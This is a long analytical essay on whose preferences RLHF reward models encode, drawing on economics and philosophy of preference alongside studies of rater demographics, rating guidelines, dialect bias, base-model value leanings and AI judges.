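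However, a social origin doesn't discredit a preference. Someone who learned to value kindness from their parents has as good a claim to a kind reply as someone who came to value it alone. If social causes disqualified a preference, reward models would have almost nothing left to learn. Social causes would also disqualify the critics' preference for independent judgement, since people learn that from others too.

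George Stigler and Gary Becker offered a different reply in their 1977 essay *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They proposed that, as a research method, economists treat tastes as stable and explain changes in behaviour by changes in incomes and prices, broadly understood. An economist who can invoke a change of taste whenever behaviour changes can explain any result, and therefore learns little from the explanation.

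The method works well on some puzzles about raters. Suppose a rater chooses the more confident of two replies when paid per comparison, and the more accurate one when paid by the hour. One explanation is that the rater always preferred accuracy, but checking facts costs them money when they are paid per comparison. This is simpler than saying that piecework changed the rater's values, and it predicts that the rater will go back to choosing accurate replies if the developer brings back hourly pay.

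Hirschman objects that Stigler and Becker equate changes of preference with changes in inscrutable, capricious tastes, and so leave out people who reconsider their values. He says they take a person's demand for music or heroin as given when they contrast beneficial addictions with harmful ones. His objection shows a limit on what their method can explain, but it doesn't show that social influences usually change underlying tastes.

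Even if Stigler and Becker are right that tastes are stable, a rater who values accuracy may choose the more confident reply when checking the facts would reduce their pay. An economist who knows how the rater was paid can separate the taste for accuracy from the effect of pay. But a reward model trained only on the two replies and the choice would learn that people prefer confidence. Stable tastes therefore help a developer only if the data also describe the conditions under which raters chose.

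### One rater in three roles

Lambert and colleagues' remark about the context of the task bears most directly on the claim that preferences depend on roles. The economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known argument for a similar claim in *Rational Fools* (1977). He criticised economists for expecting one preference ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. He wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

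Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. People act from sympathy when another person's suffering makes them feel worse and they want to relieve it, and from commitment when they do what they think is right even though they expect to be worse off for it. A rater who finds comforting language embarrassing might choose the warm reply because they believe a frightened person needs it. That choice would be weak evidence of what the rater would enjoy reading.

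An obvious fix is to give each person two orderings, one for their own interests and one for their moral judgements, as the economist John Harsanyi did. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains Sen's objection that this provides no basis for choosing when the two conflict. Sen proposed adding "rankings of preference rankings". Suppose a rater would order the replies one way for comfort, another for usefulness and a third under the developer's guidelines. They might also think it better to act on the usefulness ranking than on the comfort one. A pairwise comparison records the rater's choice without identifying which ranking they used.

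Lambert and colleagues also cite an earlier paper by Sen (1973) for the difference between asking what a person wants and asking which of two things is better. Rating instructions often don't distinguish between the two. "Which response is better?" could mean better for the rater, better for the user, or better by the written standards the rater has read.

Suppose the same rater judges the warm and blunt replies to the panicking speaker in three settings. As a private person, they imagine giving the talk themselves. As a paid worker, they follow guidelines that favour short replies. As a citizen, they consider how an assistant should treat everyone who asks for this kind of help, and worry a little about people turning to software for comfort. The win rates below are invented, and the last column applies to a starting model that was equally likely to give either reply.

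| Setting | Chooses the warm reply | Margin for the warm reply | Warm replies after training at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private person | 80% | 1.39 | 99.9% |
| Paid worker | 30% | −0.85 | 1.4% |
| Citizen | 60% | 0.41 | 88% |
| All three, in equal numbers | 57% | 0.27 | 79% |

If the developer pools the records, the assistant gives the blunt reply about a fifth of the time, which doesn't match the rate in any of the three settings. The rater's role is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context. Ordinary datasets probably contain fewer citizens and many more paid workers than this example, so the pooled score would reflect the guidelines more strongly.

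Defenders of a single utility function can answer with the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It shows that a person whose choices among gambles are consistent in certain ways can be represented as maximising expected utility. Lambert and colleagues object that the theorem neglects how biology, psychology and culture influence decisions. But its conditions concern whether preferences are consistent, not where they come from, so socially formed preferences can satisfy them.

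Roles pose a greater difficulty, because the rater above prefers the warm reply in one role and the blunt reply in another. An economist can restore consistency by describing the options more finely, so that "choosing the blunt reply as a worker under these guidelines" and "receiving the blunt reply before my own talk" are different options. The single function then still works, but it needs the role as an input. A reward model that reads only the prompt and the response can't represent that function.

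### Paid answers and public answers

Paid raters have reasons for their choices that have little to do with the responses they compare. In *The Market and the Forum*, an essay on theories of democracy, Elster (1986) points out that expressing a preference is an action, which people may choose for its consequences. He has strategic voting in mind, but the point also applies to work. If a company checks how often raters agree with its own researchers, a rater who wants to keep the job has an incentive to predict what the researchers would choose.

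A rater might also follow the guidelines out of duty, which would be closer to what Sen calls commitment. The label is the same in either case. For some purposes, such as checking whether a summary contains a false date, the developer wants the guidelines to override raters' own preferences.

Answers given as a citizen raise a different issue. Elster accepts that consumers should get what they choose when the options differ only in how they affect the consumer. But political choices also affect other people, who may legitimately object to some of the preferences behind them. He thinks social choice theory, which studies rules for combining individual preferences, confuses behaviour that suits the market with behaviour that suits the forum, where citizens argue in public.

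Suppose a landlord asks an assistant for a letter persuading a departing tenant to give up a deposit. One draft is forceful and omits the tenant's right to dispute the deduction, while the other mentions it. A rater who imagines being the landlord may well prefer the forceful draft. The same rater, asked what an assistant should write for every landlord, may prefer the draft that mentions the tenant's right. Neither has to be the rater's true preference, because the rater is answering a different question in each case, but the tenant benefits only if the second preference is used as the rule.

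The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar point about law in *Preferences and Politics* (1991). People may support high-quality broadcasting as citizens while mostly watching sitcoms as consumers, and he argued that a democracy may act on their considered aspirations. A developer who relied only on clicks or quick comparisons would learn what people choose as consumers but not what they support as citizens.

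Social settings can make people choose things they wish nobody offered. Sunstein (2024) explains in *Goods that people buy but wish did not exist* that people sometimes pay for a product they don't enjoy because going without would send an unwanted signal to friends or colleagues. Office workers might use an assistant to polish every email because everyone else's emails are polished, while wishing the whole office would stop. If a developer showed them a polished email and a plain one, they would pick the polished one, but comparing drafts cannot reveal that they would prefer an office without the assistant.

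According to Lambert and colleagues, some behavioural economists take a more radical position and doubt that preferences exist at all. What researchers call a preference may be a tool for indirectly capturing psychological tendencies, perceived norms, ethical duties, commitments to social order and legal constraints. Lambert and colleagues cite a 2014 article by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast on the foundations of the rule of law for this position.

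Even if preferences did not exist apart from social relations, a reward model could still predict choices, since the Bradley-Terry model can fit comparisons even when raters have no scores in their heads. Problems would arise when the assistant was used in a new setting. A rater in a country where only pharmacists may recommend doses might reject a reply that recommends one. If the reward model treats this as a dislike of direct medical advice, it will penalise the same reply in countries without that rule.

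The claim about roles can be true even if the radical position is false and some preferences barely depend on roles. A preference for a summary with the right date probably changes little between home and work, but preferences about tone, loyalty to the user and fairness to third parties could change a lot.

### When people stop wanting what they can't have

A fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster uses the fable to question whether preferences deserve to be satisfied as they stand. Social choice theory takes the people, the options and the preferences as given, and assumes that the options don't influence the preferences. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, because he doesn't want them. But he doesn't want them because he thinks he can't have them, so his preference can hardly justify keeping them from him.

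The fox's dislike of grapes is an adaptive preference, meaning that it has adjusted to the options he believes are available. Elster says his objection would remain even if economists could measure how strongly people feel and compare their feelings. A better voting rule would count the fox's dislike more accurately, but he would still dislike grapes only because he thinks he can't have them.

Suppose assistants have always handled a rater's first language badly, and the rater now chooses replies in English. If the first-language reply is full of errors, choosing English is good judgement. The preference is adaptive if the rater would still choose English over an equally good reply in their first language, because they gave up long ago on getting one. A developer who trained on these choices would see little demand for that language and have little reason to improve how the assistant handles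 it.

The limited range of responses in preference data makes it more plausible that raters' preferences adapt to what they are offered. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that models rarely gave responses reflecting traditional values, and raters who want such responses may eventually stop expecting them. But the study measured what the models offered and doesn't show that anyone's preferences adapted.

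Elster also describes counter-adaptive preferences, in which people want something more because it is forbidden. Some users may want a response mainly because the assistant refuses to give it. If a developer trained the assistant to satisfy these users' demands, the response would lose its appeal once the assistant supplied it.

He treats both as failures of autonomy, which concerns how a preference arose. His other examples include conformity, the urge to be different, an obsession with novelty and an unreasonable resistance to it. But he admits that he can't define autonomy positively. He calls it "a singularly unhelpful explanation" to say that irrelevant causes haven't shaped a preference, because this doesn't specify which causes are irrelevant.

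Conformity matters when raters can see one another's answers or their employer rewards agreement. Elster distinguishes being influenced by other people's desires from wanting to be like them. A rater might come to like warm replies because colleagues do, without caring whether their choices match. Elster would trust a democratic decision more if some people voted against it, since a unanimous vote could come from conformists who would each have dissented if there had been a minority to join. By the same reasoning, 90% agreement among raters who discuss every pair is weaker evidence of their preferences than 90% agreement among raters who work separately.

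Elster separates a preference's autonomy from its morality, which concerns what the preference is for. A rater who prefers a reply because it humiliates someone has a spiteful preference, and reaching it independently wouldn't make it any better. Conformity can also produce admirable desires. A developer who wants to exclude cruel replies therefore doesn't need a theory of how raters became cruel, and a theory of how preferences form won't identify every cruel preference.

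Some feminist philosophers dispute Elster's picture of autonomy. He says that in his examples the change comes from outside the person, which makes the preference less their own. *Relational Autonomy* (2000), a collection edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, presents a different approach, in which relationships can also give people the ability to judge for themselves. A new rater who learns from an experienced colleague why a reassuring medical answer is dangerous has changed their preference under outside influence, but probably understands their own choice better. A rater who adopts the same view out of fear of a supervisor has gained no such understanding. On this approach, whether a preference is someone's own depends on whether the relationship behind it supports their judgement or dominates it, not just on whether the influence came from outside.

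### Who may discount a preference?

If some preferences deserve less weight, somebody has to identify them. Developers are an awkward choice, because a company that could declare its critics' preferences adaptive would have an excuse to ignore every complaint about its product. Telling the rater who chooses English that they don't know what they want would also be insulting, especially if nobody has asked why they chose it.

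Elster anticipates this reply from a social choice theorist, who might agree that spiteful and adaptive preferences are undesirable but argue that power-seeking people would misuse any institution designed to remove them. He answers that this argument depends on assuming both that censorship is the only alternative to taking preferences as given and that censorship is always objectionable.

The political theorist Robert Goodin rejects the second assumption and argues that people can acceptably censor their own preferences. For example, a rater might prefer the warm reply but ask the developer not to train on that choice, because they think assistants shouldn't encourage people to seek comfort from software. The charge of paternalism is weak here, since the rater is discounting their own preference based on their own metapreference.

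As Elster presents him, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposes that, instead of censorship of any kind, people discuss a decision in public until they reach a rational agreement. Nobody can argue in public that a policy is right just because it benefits them, so they have to appeal to the common good. According to the theory, people who keep doing this eventually come to care about the common good. In Habermas's critical theory, reasons can therefore change the preferences that social choice theory takes as inputs.

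Elster has much sympathy for this view but doubts that discussion can do so much. Participants would come disproportionately from privileged groups, and some would be after power. Time is limited, so people would still have to vote before they all agreed. Discussion can also spread shared biases, produce agreement through conformity, or leave people worse off if it persuades only some of them to act for the common good. He concludes that changing preferences through discussion can supplement counting them but never replace it.

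One of his objections applies to companies as much as to citizens. People often adopt whichever theory of the common good favours them, and they can do this sincerely, through wishful thinking. An assistant's developer might come to believe that long conversations make users happier if those conversations also make the company money. If that developer decided which preferences to discount, good intentions would do little to prevent self-serving choices.

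It could also be said that elections count socially formed views. Parties, families and newspapers influence voters, and nobody proposes to cancel votes for that reason. Elster mentions the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who called the will of the people the "product" of the political process. If democracies accept this, it seems unfair to hold reward models to a stricter standard.

The comparison with voting defeats any argument that social influence alone makes a preference unfit to count, but it supports RLHF less directly. Voters know they are taking part in a collective decision, can hear opponents criticise the options, and usually get another chance to vote. A secret ballot protects them from pressure by their employers. A rater may not know which product their choices will affect, usually can't propose a third response, and works for a company that may check their answers. People accept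 election results partly because of the safeguards voters have, and counting raters' choices like votes doesn't give raters those safeguards.

Developers can still make modest use of the idea of adaptive preferences, despite the risk of paternalism. A developer who suspects that raters have given up on replies in their own language can commission some good ones and show them alongside equally good English replies. The developer should ask again once raters are used to having both, because an early switch might only reflect novelty. If raters still choose English, the developer should accept the answer, and if many switch, they have done so without being overruled.

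### Which answer should the reward model learn?

The three roles give the developer three different answers about the panicking speaker. I can't see a reason to prefer the same role on every prompt, and neither Sen nor Elster offers such a reason.

 The choice depends mainly on who has to live with the reply.

Tone mostly affects the person who asked, so the private answer should count most there. A citizen who dislikes sympathetic software has little right to deny it to a nervous stranger. The landlord's letter is different because the tenant never agreed to the landlord's preferences, and someone answering as a citizen considers both of them. Many prompts fall between these cases. If sympathetic replies gradually led people to stop confiding in friends, an assistant's tone would become a public question too.

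The rater's answer shows how they applied the guidelines and isn't independent evidence of what people want, so the weight it deserves depends on whether the guidelines are defensible. A developer may need exactly this kind of answer, for example when trained raters apply a medical standard that most users couldn't assess. But when the guidelines already determined the answer, it is misleading for the developer to describe it as a human preference.

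Developers could find out how much the distinction matters by showing raters the same pairs and randomly varying the question between "Which reply would you want?" and "Which reply should an assistant give to anyone who asks this?" They would store the question with each answer and keep the pay and guidelines the same. With 100 independent answers to each question, they could usually detect a gap as large as 80% versus 60%, but they would need several hundred answers to each question to detect a gap of ten points.

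If the two questions produced nearly the same win rates for a type of prompt, developers could reasonably pool the answers. If the rates differed, developers would have to decide which question should guide the assistant's behaviour and state their choice, because collecting more comparisons under a vague instruction to pick the "better" reply wouldn't settle it.

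## Whose preferences does a reward model end up encoding?

Each stage of building a reward model can shift its scores towards somebody's preferences, and the raters' own preferences aren't always the strongest influence. The developer first decides what to ask and finds people to answer. Their answers depend on the guidelines they read and the responses they see, and some people supply far more answers than others. The developer then uses these answers to train a base model that already favours some words over others.

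### Who gets hired

OpenAI described its raters for InstructGPT in unusual detail. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, which supplies data workers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that 19 of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, which works out at four, four and three people. More than half of the contractors didn't reply, so these figures give only a rough picture.

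OpenAI also chose these contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers set a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with their own answers. This is a reasonable way to find careful readers, but it also favors people who share the researchers' taste. Suppose a ranking test has 20 pairs, 12 that differ in factual accuracy and 8 that differ in tone. A candidate who gets every factual pair right but agrees with the researchers on only two of the tone pairs scores 70% and fails. A less accurate candidate who misses three factual pairs but agrees on all eight tone pairs scores 85% and passes.

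The researchers tried to recruit people with a range of backgrounds. They couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech.

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) looked for similar information about six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Anthropic's first raters for HH-RLHF were American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Anthropic picked the most prolific ones and didn't screen them for agreement. This avoids selecting people who think like the researchers, but it favours those with many hours free for such work. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gives a few more details about the raters for OpenAI's model of the same name, which answered questions by searching the web. For OpenAI's earlier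 work on Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues published the results of an optional survey of the raters.

| Project | Year | What the developer published about its raters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Reddit summaries | 2020 | 62% of survey respondents were women, and respondents were more likely to be White and American |
| WebGPT | 2021 | 56 contractors, usually with a degree |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | About 40 contractors, with survey answers from 19 |
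| HH-RLHF | 2022 | All in the US, 68% White, about 80% aged 45 or younger, over 70% with a degree |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | About 1.4 million comparisons, but no number of raters and no demographics |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 2023–2025 | No further information about who the raters were |
| Claude 4 | 2025 | Outside platforms hire and manage the workers |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | Vendors supply human data, which Meta combines with synthetic data |

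Developers published less documentation as their products became more important. For the recent models, outsiders can't find out how many raters there were, where they lived, how the developer trained them or how many labels each one supplied. Of the six model families, only Claude has a published set of human preference data behind it, and that set dates from 2022. Chalkidis worked from public documents up to September 2025, so the survey would miss any detailed records of raters that developers chose not to release.

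### What the guidelines decide

While raters were labelling InstructGPT's training data, their instructions put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, the researchers reversed the order.

Suppose a user asks how to come off a prescribed sedative. One answer gives a full schedule for reducing the dose, and the other gives less detail and tells the user to speak to the prescriber first. A rater following the training instructions might well choose the schedule. The evaluation instructions treat medical advice as high-stakes, so the same rater following them should choose the cautious answer. A reward model trained on the first choice would score the schedule higher.

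As an exception, the evaluation instructions also allow raters to prefer a much more helpful answer if it is only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes are low. In borderline cases, raters should pick the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This allows a rater's personal taste to influence the ratings, although the rest of the document is meant to constrain it.

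Other developers added other priorities. Alibaba's criteria for Qwen 2.5 include conciseness, so a rater who prefers thorough answers has to set that preference aside. Meta told the people who wrote example answers for Llama 2 to put harmlessness first when a prompt could lead to a problematic response. Chalkidis found that developers rarely explain what raters should do when two objectives conflict. For three of the six model families, the documents include no information about who chose the objectives.

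Yet the companies behind all six model families aim at some version of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, a framework that Askell et al. proposed at Anthropic in 2021. Chalkidis calls that group an "undeclared authority" because other companies adopted its framework without much discussion of whether it was right. A few researchers may therefore influence models whose raters have never heard of them.

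### Which prompts and responses raters see

Raters can express preferences only about subjects that come up in the prompts. Customers wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, and contractors wrote the rest. At an average of 5.35 prompts per customer, the customers' prompts came from roughly 5,000 early users of OpenAI's API. Ouyang and colleagues estimate that at least 99% of the project's data was in English.

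Contractors tagged only 7.7% of the reward model's training prompts as asking for opinions and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgement. The reward model therefore scored answers to moral questions mostly by extrapolating from raters' judgements of stories, summaries and lists of ideas. Some of those judgements also reveal values, since a rater may reject a story for being cruel. But when direct examples are scarce, other influences, including the base model, have more effect on the scores.

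For HH-RLHF and Llama 2, raters wrote the prompts themselves, so their interests and imagination determined the range of topics. The responses limit raters' choices further, since language models seldom express the traditional values that some raters would prefer.

Filters then remove some of the raters' choices. Anthropic kept a comparison only if the rater had chosen something stronger than the weakest preference setting. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs each. One uses the weakest setting 40 times because they dislike exaggeration, and the other uses it 10 times. The dataset keeps 60 choices from the first rater and 90 from the second, so the more emphatic rater has 50% more influence.

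### How many labels each rater supplies

Raters don't contribute equally even without a filter. For *WebGPT*, five of the 56 contractors provided around half of the data, which included example answers as well as comparisons.

An invented example with similar proportions shows why this matters. Five of 40 raters supply half the labels and choose reply A 80% of the time. The other 35 supply the remaining half and choose A 40% of the time. Counted by label, A's win rate is

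0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%

Counted by rater, it is

(5 × 80% + 35 × 40%) / 40 = 45%

| Way of counting | Win rate of A | Margin for A | Share of A after training at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label counts equally | 60% | 0.41 | 88% |
| Every rater counts equally | 45% | −0.20 | 27% |

The last column assumes the starting model was equally likely to give either reply. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training gives equal weight to each label, rather than each rater, because each label adds one term to the loss. As a result, each of the five busiest raters has seven times the influence of any other rater, and the assistant usually gives a reply that most raters tend to reject.

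A developer can correct this by dividing each label's weight by the number of labels its rater supplied. This makes the estimate noisier, because it relies heavily on raters who supplied few labels. If there are 4,000 labels in the example, the weighted estimate is about as noisy as one from 2,560 equally weighted labels. The correction may also discard useful experience. If the five busiest raters are the most careful and the disagreement is about facts, weighting all labels equally could be better. If the disagreement is about tone, there is no obvious reason to give someone seven times as much weight for working more hours.

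Weighting raters equally still doesn't make 40 contractors representative of millions of users. Even if a developer had drawn the 40 at random from its users, and each had a firm preference between two replies, a 45% share for one reply would be compatible with anything from about 30% to 60% among all users. Collecting more labels from the same 40 people wouldn't narrow that range. The developer would need more raters and enough information about them to compare them with its users.

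### Do reward models share anyone's opinions?

Another approach is to examine the finished reward models instead of the raters. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with Americans' answers to 493 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. The survey data cover 60 groups defined by characteristics such as age, income, religion and political party.

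Elle had each reward model score every possible answer to a survey question, then converted the scores to percentages using softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. Elle compared these percentages with the share of each group that chose each answer. The comparison depends on how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to match the other. A perfect match scores 1 and the worst possible match scores 0.

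The models differed widely in how well they matched people overall, but the groups tended to fall in a similar order from best matched to worst. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. It was higher for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), but close to zero for citizenship (0.05). The best-matched groups included people from the American South, people with less formal education, those earning under $30,000 a year and those who gave their party as "Other". The worst-matched were some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

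These results are surprising for models trained largely on the choices of educated raters, and the method may explain some of them. Suppose a reward model gives the same score to all four ordered answers to a question, which softmax turns into 25% each. One group's answers split 30–30–20–20 and another's split 70–20–5–5. The model matches the first group at 0.93 and the second at 0.65, although its scores favor none of the answers. A reward model with nearly flat scores will therefore look closest to groups whose members disagree or answer somewhat at random, and furthest from groups with firm, shared views. Several such models would also rank the groups similarly. Repeating the comparison with a model that scores every answer equally would show how much of the 0.67 comes from this effect.

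Using softmax is an assumption that follows from the Bradley-Terry model if the scores predict how often raters would pick each answer as a response. But raters may pick what they think an assistant should say rather than what they believe themselves. The reward models were also trained on conversations, so a question followed by a list of options is an unusual input for them.

Elle ran the models in 2024, and most of them dated from 2023, so the rankings may not hold for current ones. Prompts that described a person from the target group, or told the model to answer as one, did not reliably improve the match. This suggests that developers can't get scores for a particular group from these models by prompting alone.

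### Is there a political leaning?

Studies of political leaning reach different answers partly because they measure different things. Hartmann et al. (2023) described the early ChatGPT as pro-environmental and left-libertarian, based on its answers to political questions. They tested a finished assistant, whose behaviour depends on its starting model, instructions and refusal rules as well as its reward model. Röttger et al. (2024) showed that such questionnaires are fragile, since assistants often refuse or change their answer when the format changes.

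Elle's method avoids refusals because a reward model always returns a score. Its results show no simple lean to the left or right. The models matched people outside the main parties better than they matched committed partisans, but flat scores would also produce this pattern. The high correlation for parties is less impressive than it looks because models are more likely to agree by chance on the order of a handful of groups than on the order of 60.

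Fulay et al. (2024) found political bias in reward models but left its source open. The bias could come from the raters, the guidelines or the base model. A developer could separate these causes by training several reward models that differ in only one of them. Researchers have now done this for the base model, though they tested words about personal values instead of party politics.

### When the prompt is in a different dialect

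A reward model can also serve some users less well because of how they write. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and used rule-based software to translate all the text from mainstream English. They then checked how often each model still scored the chosen response higher.

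Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by between one and seven percentage points and by four on average. The fall was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, a model correctly preferred a refusal when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but preferred the response that gave a number when the question was worded "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The models also scored the mainstream versions of responses higher than the translated ones, even when the prompt was in African American Language. Training on these scores would therefore push an assistant to answer in a different dialect from the user's. Mire and colleagues point out that the models' training data contained little African American Language, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy.

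The study's main weakness is its use of machine translation. Speakers had found that the translation rules preserved meaning, but in an earlier test they rated the translations only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so some of the penalty may be for awkward text. On 2,365 pairs written or translated by people, six models preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred African American Language, and two showed no clear preference. That test is also limited, because most of the texts were social media posts and the models scored them without any prompt.

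Mire and colleagues don't trace the bias to particular raters. It is also unclear whether an assistant should copy a user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is easier to condemn, since nobody benefits when a missing verb gives a user a worse judgement about privacy or medical advice.

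### What the base model contributes

Two reward models trained by the same developer on the same comparisons scored answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was a coincidence. They used a psychology dictionary that sorts words into agency, which concerns individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, which concerns relationships (love, family, friendship). They had ten leading open reward models score these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

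For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The difference was moderate. Among the ten highest-scoring words and word fragments, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so both groups favoured communion overall.

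The ten reward models also differed in other ways, including size. Three of the four Gemma-based ones had 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based one had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the difference in the underlying language models. They found it in both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions, before any reward-model training.

They also used the relationship behind DPO, by which the difference between two language models defines a reward model. If p is the probability that Gemma gives to a word and q is the probability that Llama gives to it, the implied score for moving from Gemma to Llama is log q − log p. Very rare words can have huge scores by this formula, so the researchers weighted each one by the average of the two probabilities:

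score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

When they compared the smaller models in this way, "Freedom" ranked first out of more than 85,000 words and fragments, and "Love" ranked second from last, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

### How much data it takes to narrow the gap

The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start. It narrowed during roughly the first third of training, then stopped narrowing, and remained after 77,000 comparisons.

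The researchers used a second dataset to vary the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap, and they conclude that mitigating it takes about 100,000 comparisons or more. The source of the data made little difference. But a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than the one built on Gemma, and its gap with Llama persisted at 106,000 comparisons. Two reward models from another team still showed a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team had used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too.

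The 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 may not be enough even if they meet this standard, because their subject matter also counts. A million choices between pieces of code may provide little information about how raters view freedom and love. On the other hand, the experiments used models of two or three billion parameters and a training method that leaves most of the base model's weights fixed, so full training might close the gap with less data. The experiments also tested only single words. Christian and colleagues point to earlier work in which longer answers followed the same pattern, but they don't show that a Gemma-based reward model would prefer the warm reply to the panicking speaker.

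The same paper compared words for five moral concerns. Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based ones favoured care, loyalty and sanctity, at least when the question was about the best thing. Graham et al. devised the original word list in 2009 to compare the moral language of American liberals and conservatives, and they associated care and fairness more with liberals. The base model clearly affects a reward model's values, but each family leans towards concerns from both sides, so the difference between them isn't simply one of liberal against conservative.

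A base model's leaning can also affect the trained assistant twice, because the reward model and the assistant usually start from closely related language models. Suppose the starting assistant is twice as likely to give an answer about freedom as one about love, and the reward model has inherited a margin of 0.3 in favor of freedom. At β = 5, the trained assistant's odds are 2 × exp(1.5), or about 9 to 1. With a neutral reward model, the odds would have stayed at 2 to 1. The penalty for moving away from the starting model preserves the assistant's original leaning and doesn't remove the one the reward model inherited.

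### Whose values does an AI judge apply?

When an AI judge supplies the labels, its choices depend on the people who wrote its instructions and on everything used to train it. The influence of the instruction writers is visible in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which uses written principles. According to Chalkidis, some of Claude's principles drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and others encouraged attention to non-Western perspectives. For Claude 3, Anthropic added a principle about disability rights, which Chalkidis thinks most likely came from a study in which participants asked for AI systems that adapt to disabled people.

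Anthropic defended the Declaration as one of the most representative sources it could find, since people from different legal and cultural traditions drafted it and every member state of the United Nations has ratified at least part of it. The Declaration has a better claim to represent a broad range of people than 40 contractors do. But people who agree on a text can still disagree about how to apply it. The Declaration protects dignity and privacy, but it doesn't address whether a nervous speaker needs sympathy or a plan. Anthropic also chose which parts to use, how to word them and what to add.

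The judge has to decide whatever the principle leaves open, and judges built on different base models may decide differently. Suppose the principle is to prefer the reply that shows more respect for the user. One judge might choose the warm reply because it shows concern, while another might choose the blunt reply because it assumes the user can cope. This is a conjecture, since Christian and colleagues studied reward models and word probabilities, not AI judges, but their results for instruction-tuned models make it plausible.

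A developer could test how much a written principle affects the labels by giving the same principle to several judges, and then giving one judge several different principles. If changing the judge moves the warm reply's win rate from 80% to 55%, while substituting a very different principle moves it only from 80% to 77%, the principle has little effect on the labels. Outsiders would then learn more from knowing which judge was used than from reading the principle.

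The low price of AI labels also makes the weighting problem worse. At one dollar per human comparison, the lower end of Lambert's estimate, and one cent per AI judgement, a developer who spends $500 on each gets 500 human choices and 50,000 AI choices. The raters then have about 1% of the influence. If they choose the warm reply 40% of the time and the AI judge chooses it 80% of the time, its win rate in the combined data is almost 80%.

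Earlier raters can still affect these labels indirectly. An AI judge has usually been through preference training, so it may repeat preferences it learned from people hired years earlier for a different model. Meta's report on Llama 3 says that models generated most of the training data for that stage. Companies also reuse one another's data. Meta first trained Llama 2's reward models on public datasets that included HH-RLHF and the comparisons from OpenAI's work on summaries and web search. Anthropic had first trained its own reward models on votes from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, so some of the people whose preferences shaped those scores were never hired as raters.

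Written principles have an advantage over raters' unstated tastes because outsiders can read them and object. To make use of this advantage, outsiders would also need to know which model applied the principles, what share of the labels it supplied, and what the developer did when its labels conflicted with the raters'.

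## What could replace fixed preferences as the target?

An assistant can change what its users want. Someone who gets warm replies before every presentation for a year may come to need reassurance before speaking, and will then approve of the assistant that supplies it. A developer who collects that approval will count it as success, even though the assistant helped produce it. Ruan (2026) makes the general point in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create.

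Suppose 60% of users prefer warm replies, the rest prefer blunt ones, and a developer trains on their choices at β = 5. If the starting model was equally likely to give either kind, the trained assistant gives warm replies 88% of the time, and 58% of replies match the user's preference. If a tenth of the users who preferred blunt replies get used to warm ones and switch, the share of replies that match users' preferences rises to 61% with no change in the assistant. Retraining on the new choices raises the share of warm replies to 95%, so users who still prefer blunt replies get even fewer of them. The comparisons don't show whether the users who switched found that warm replies help them or just stopped expecting anything else.

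In ordinary RLHF the feedback loop is weaker, because the rater is usually not the user. It becomes stronger when a developer collects comparisons from users inside the product, or hires raters whose expectations come from earlier assistants. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users as evidence that software can influence people on a large scale. Changing which posts people saw shifted the emotion they expressed in their own posts, but the experiment did not show that their preferences changed.

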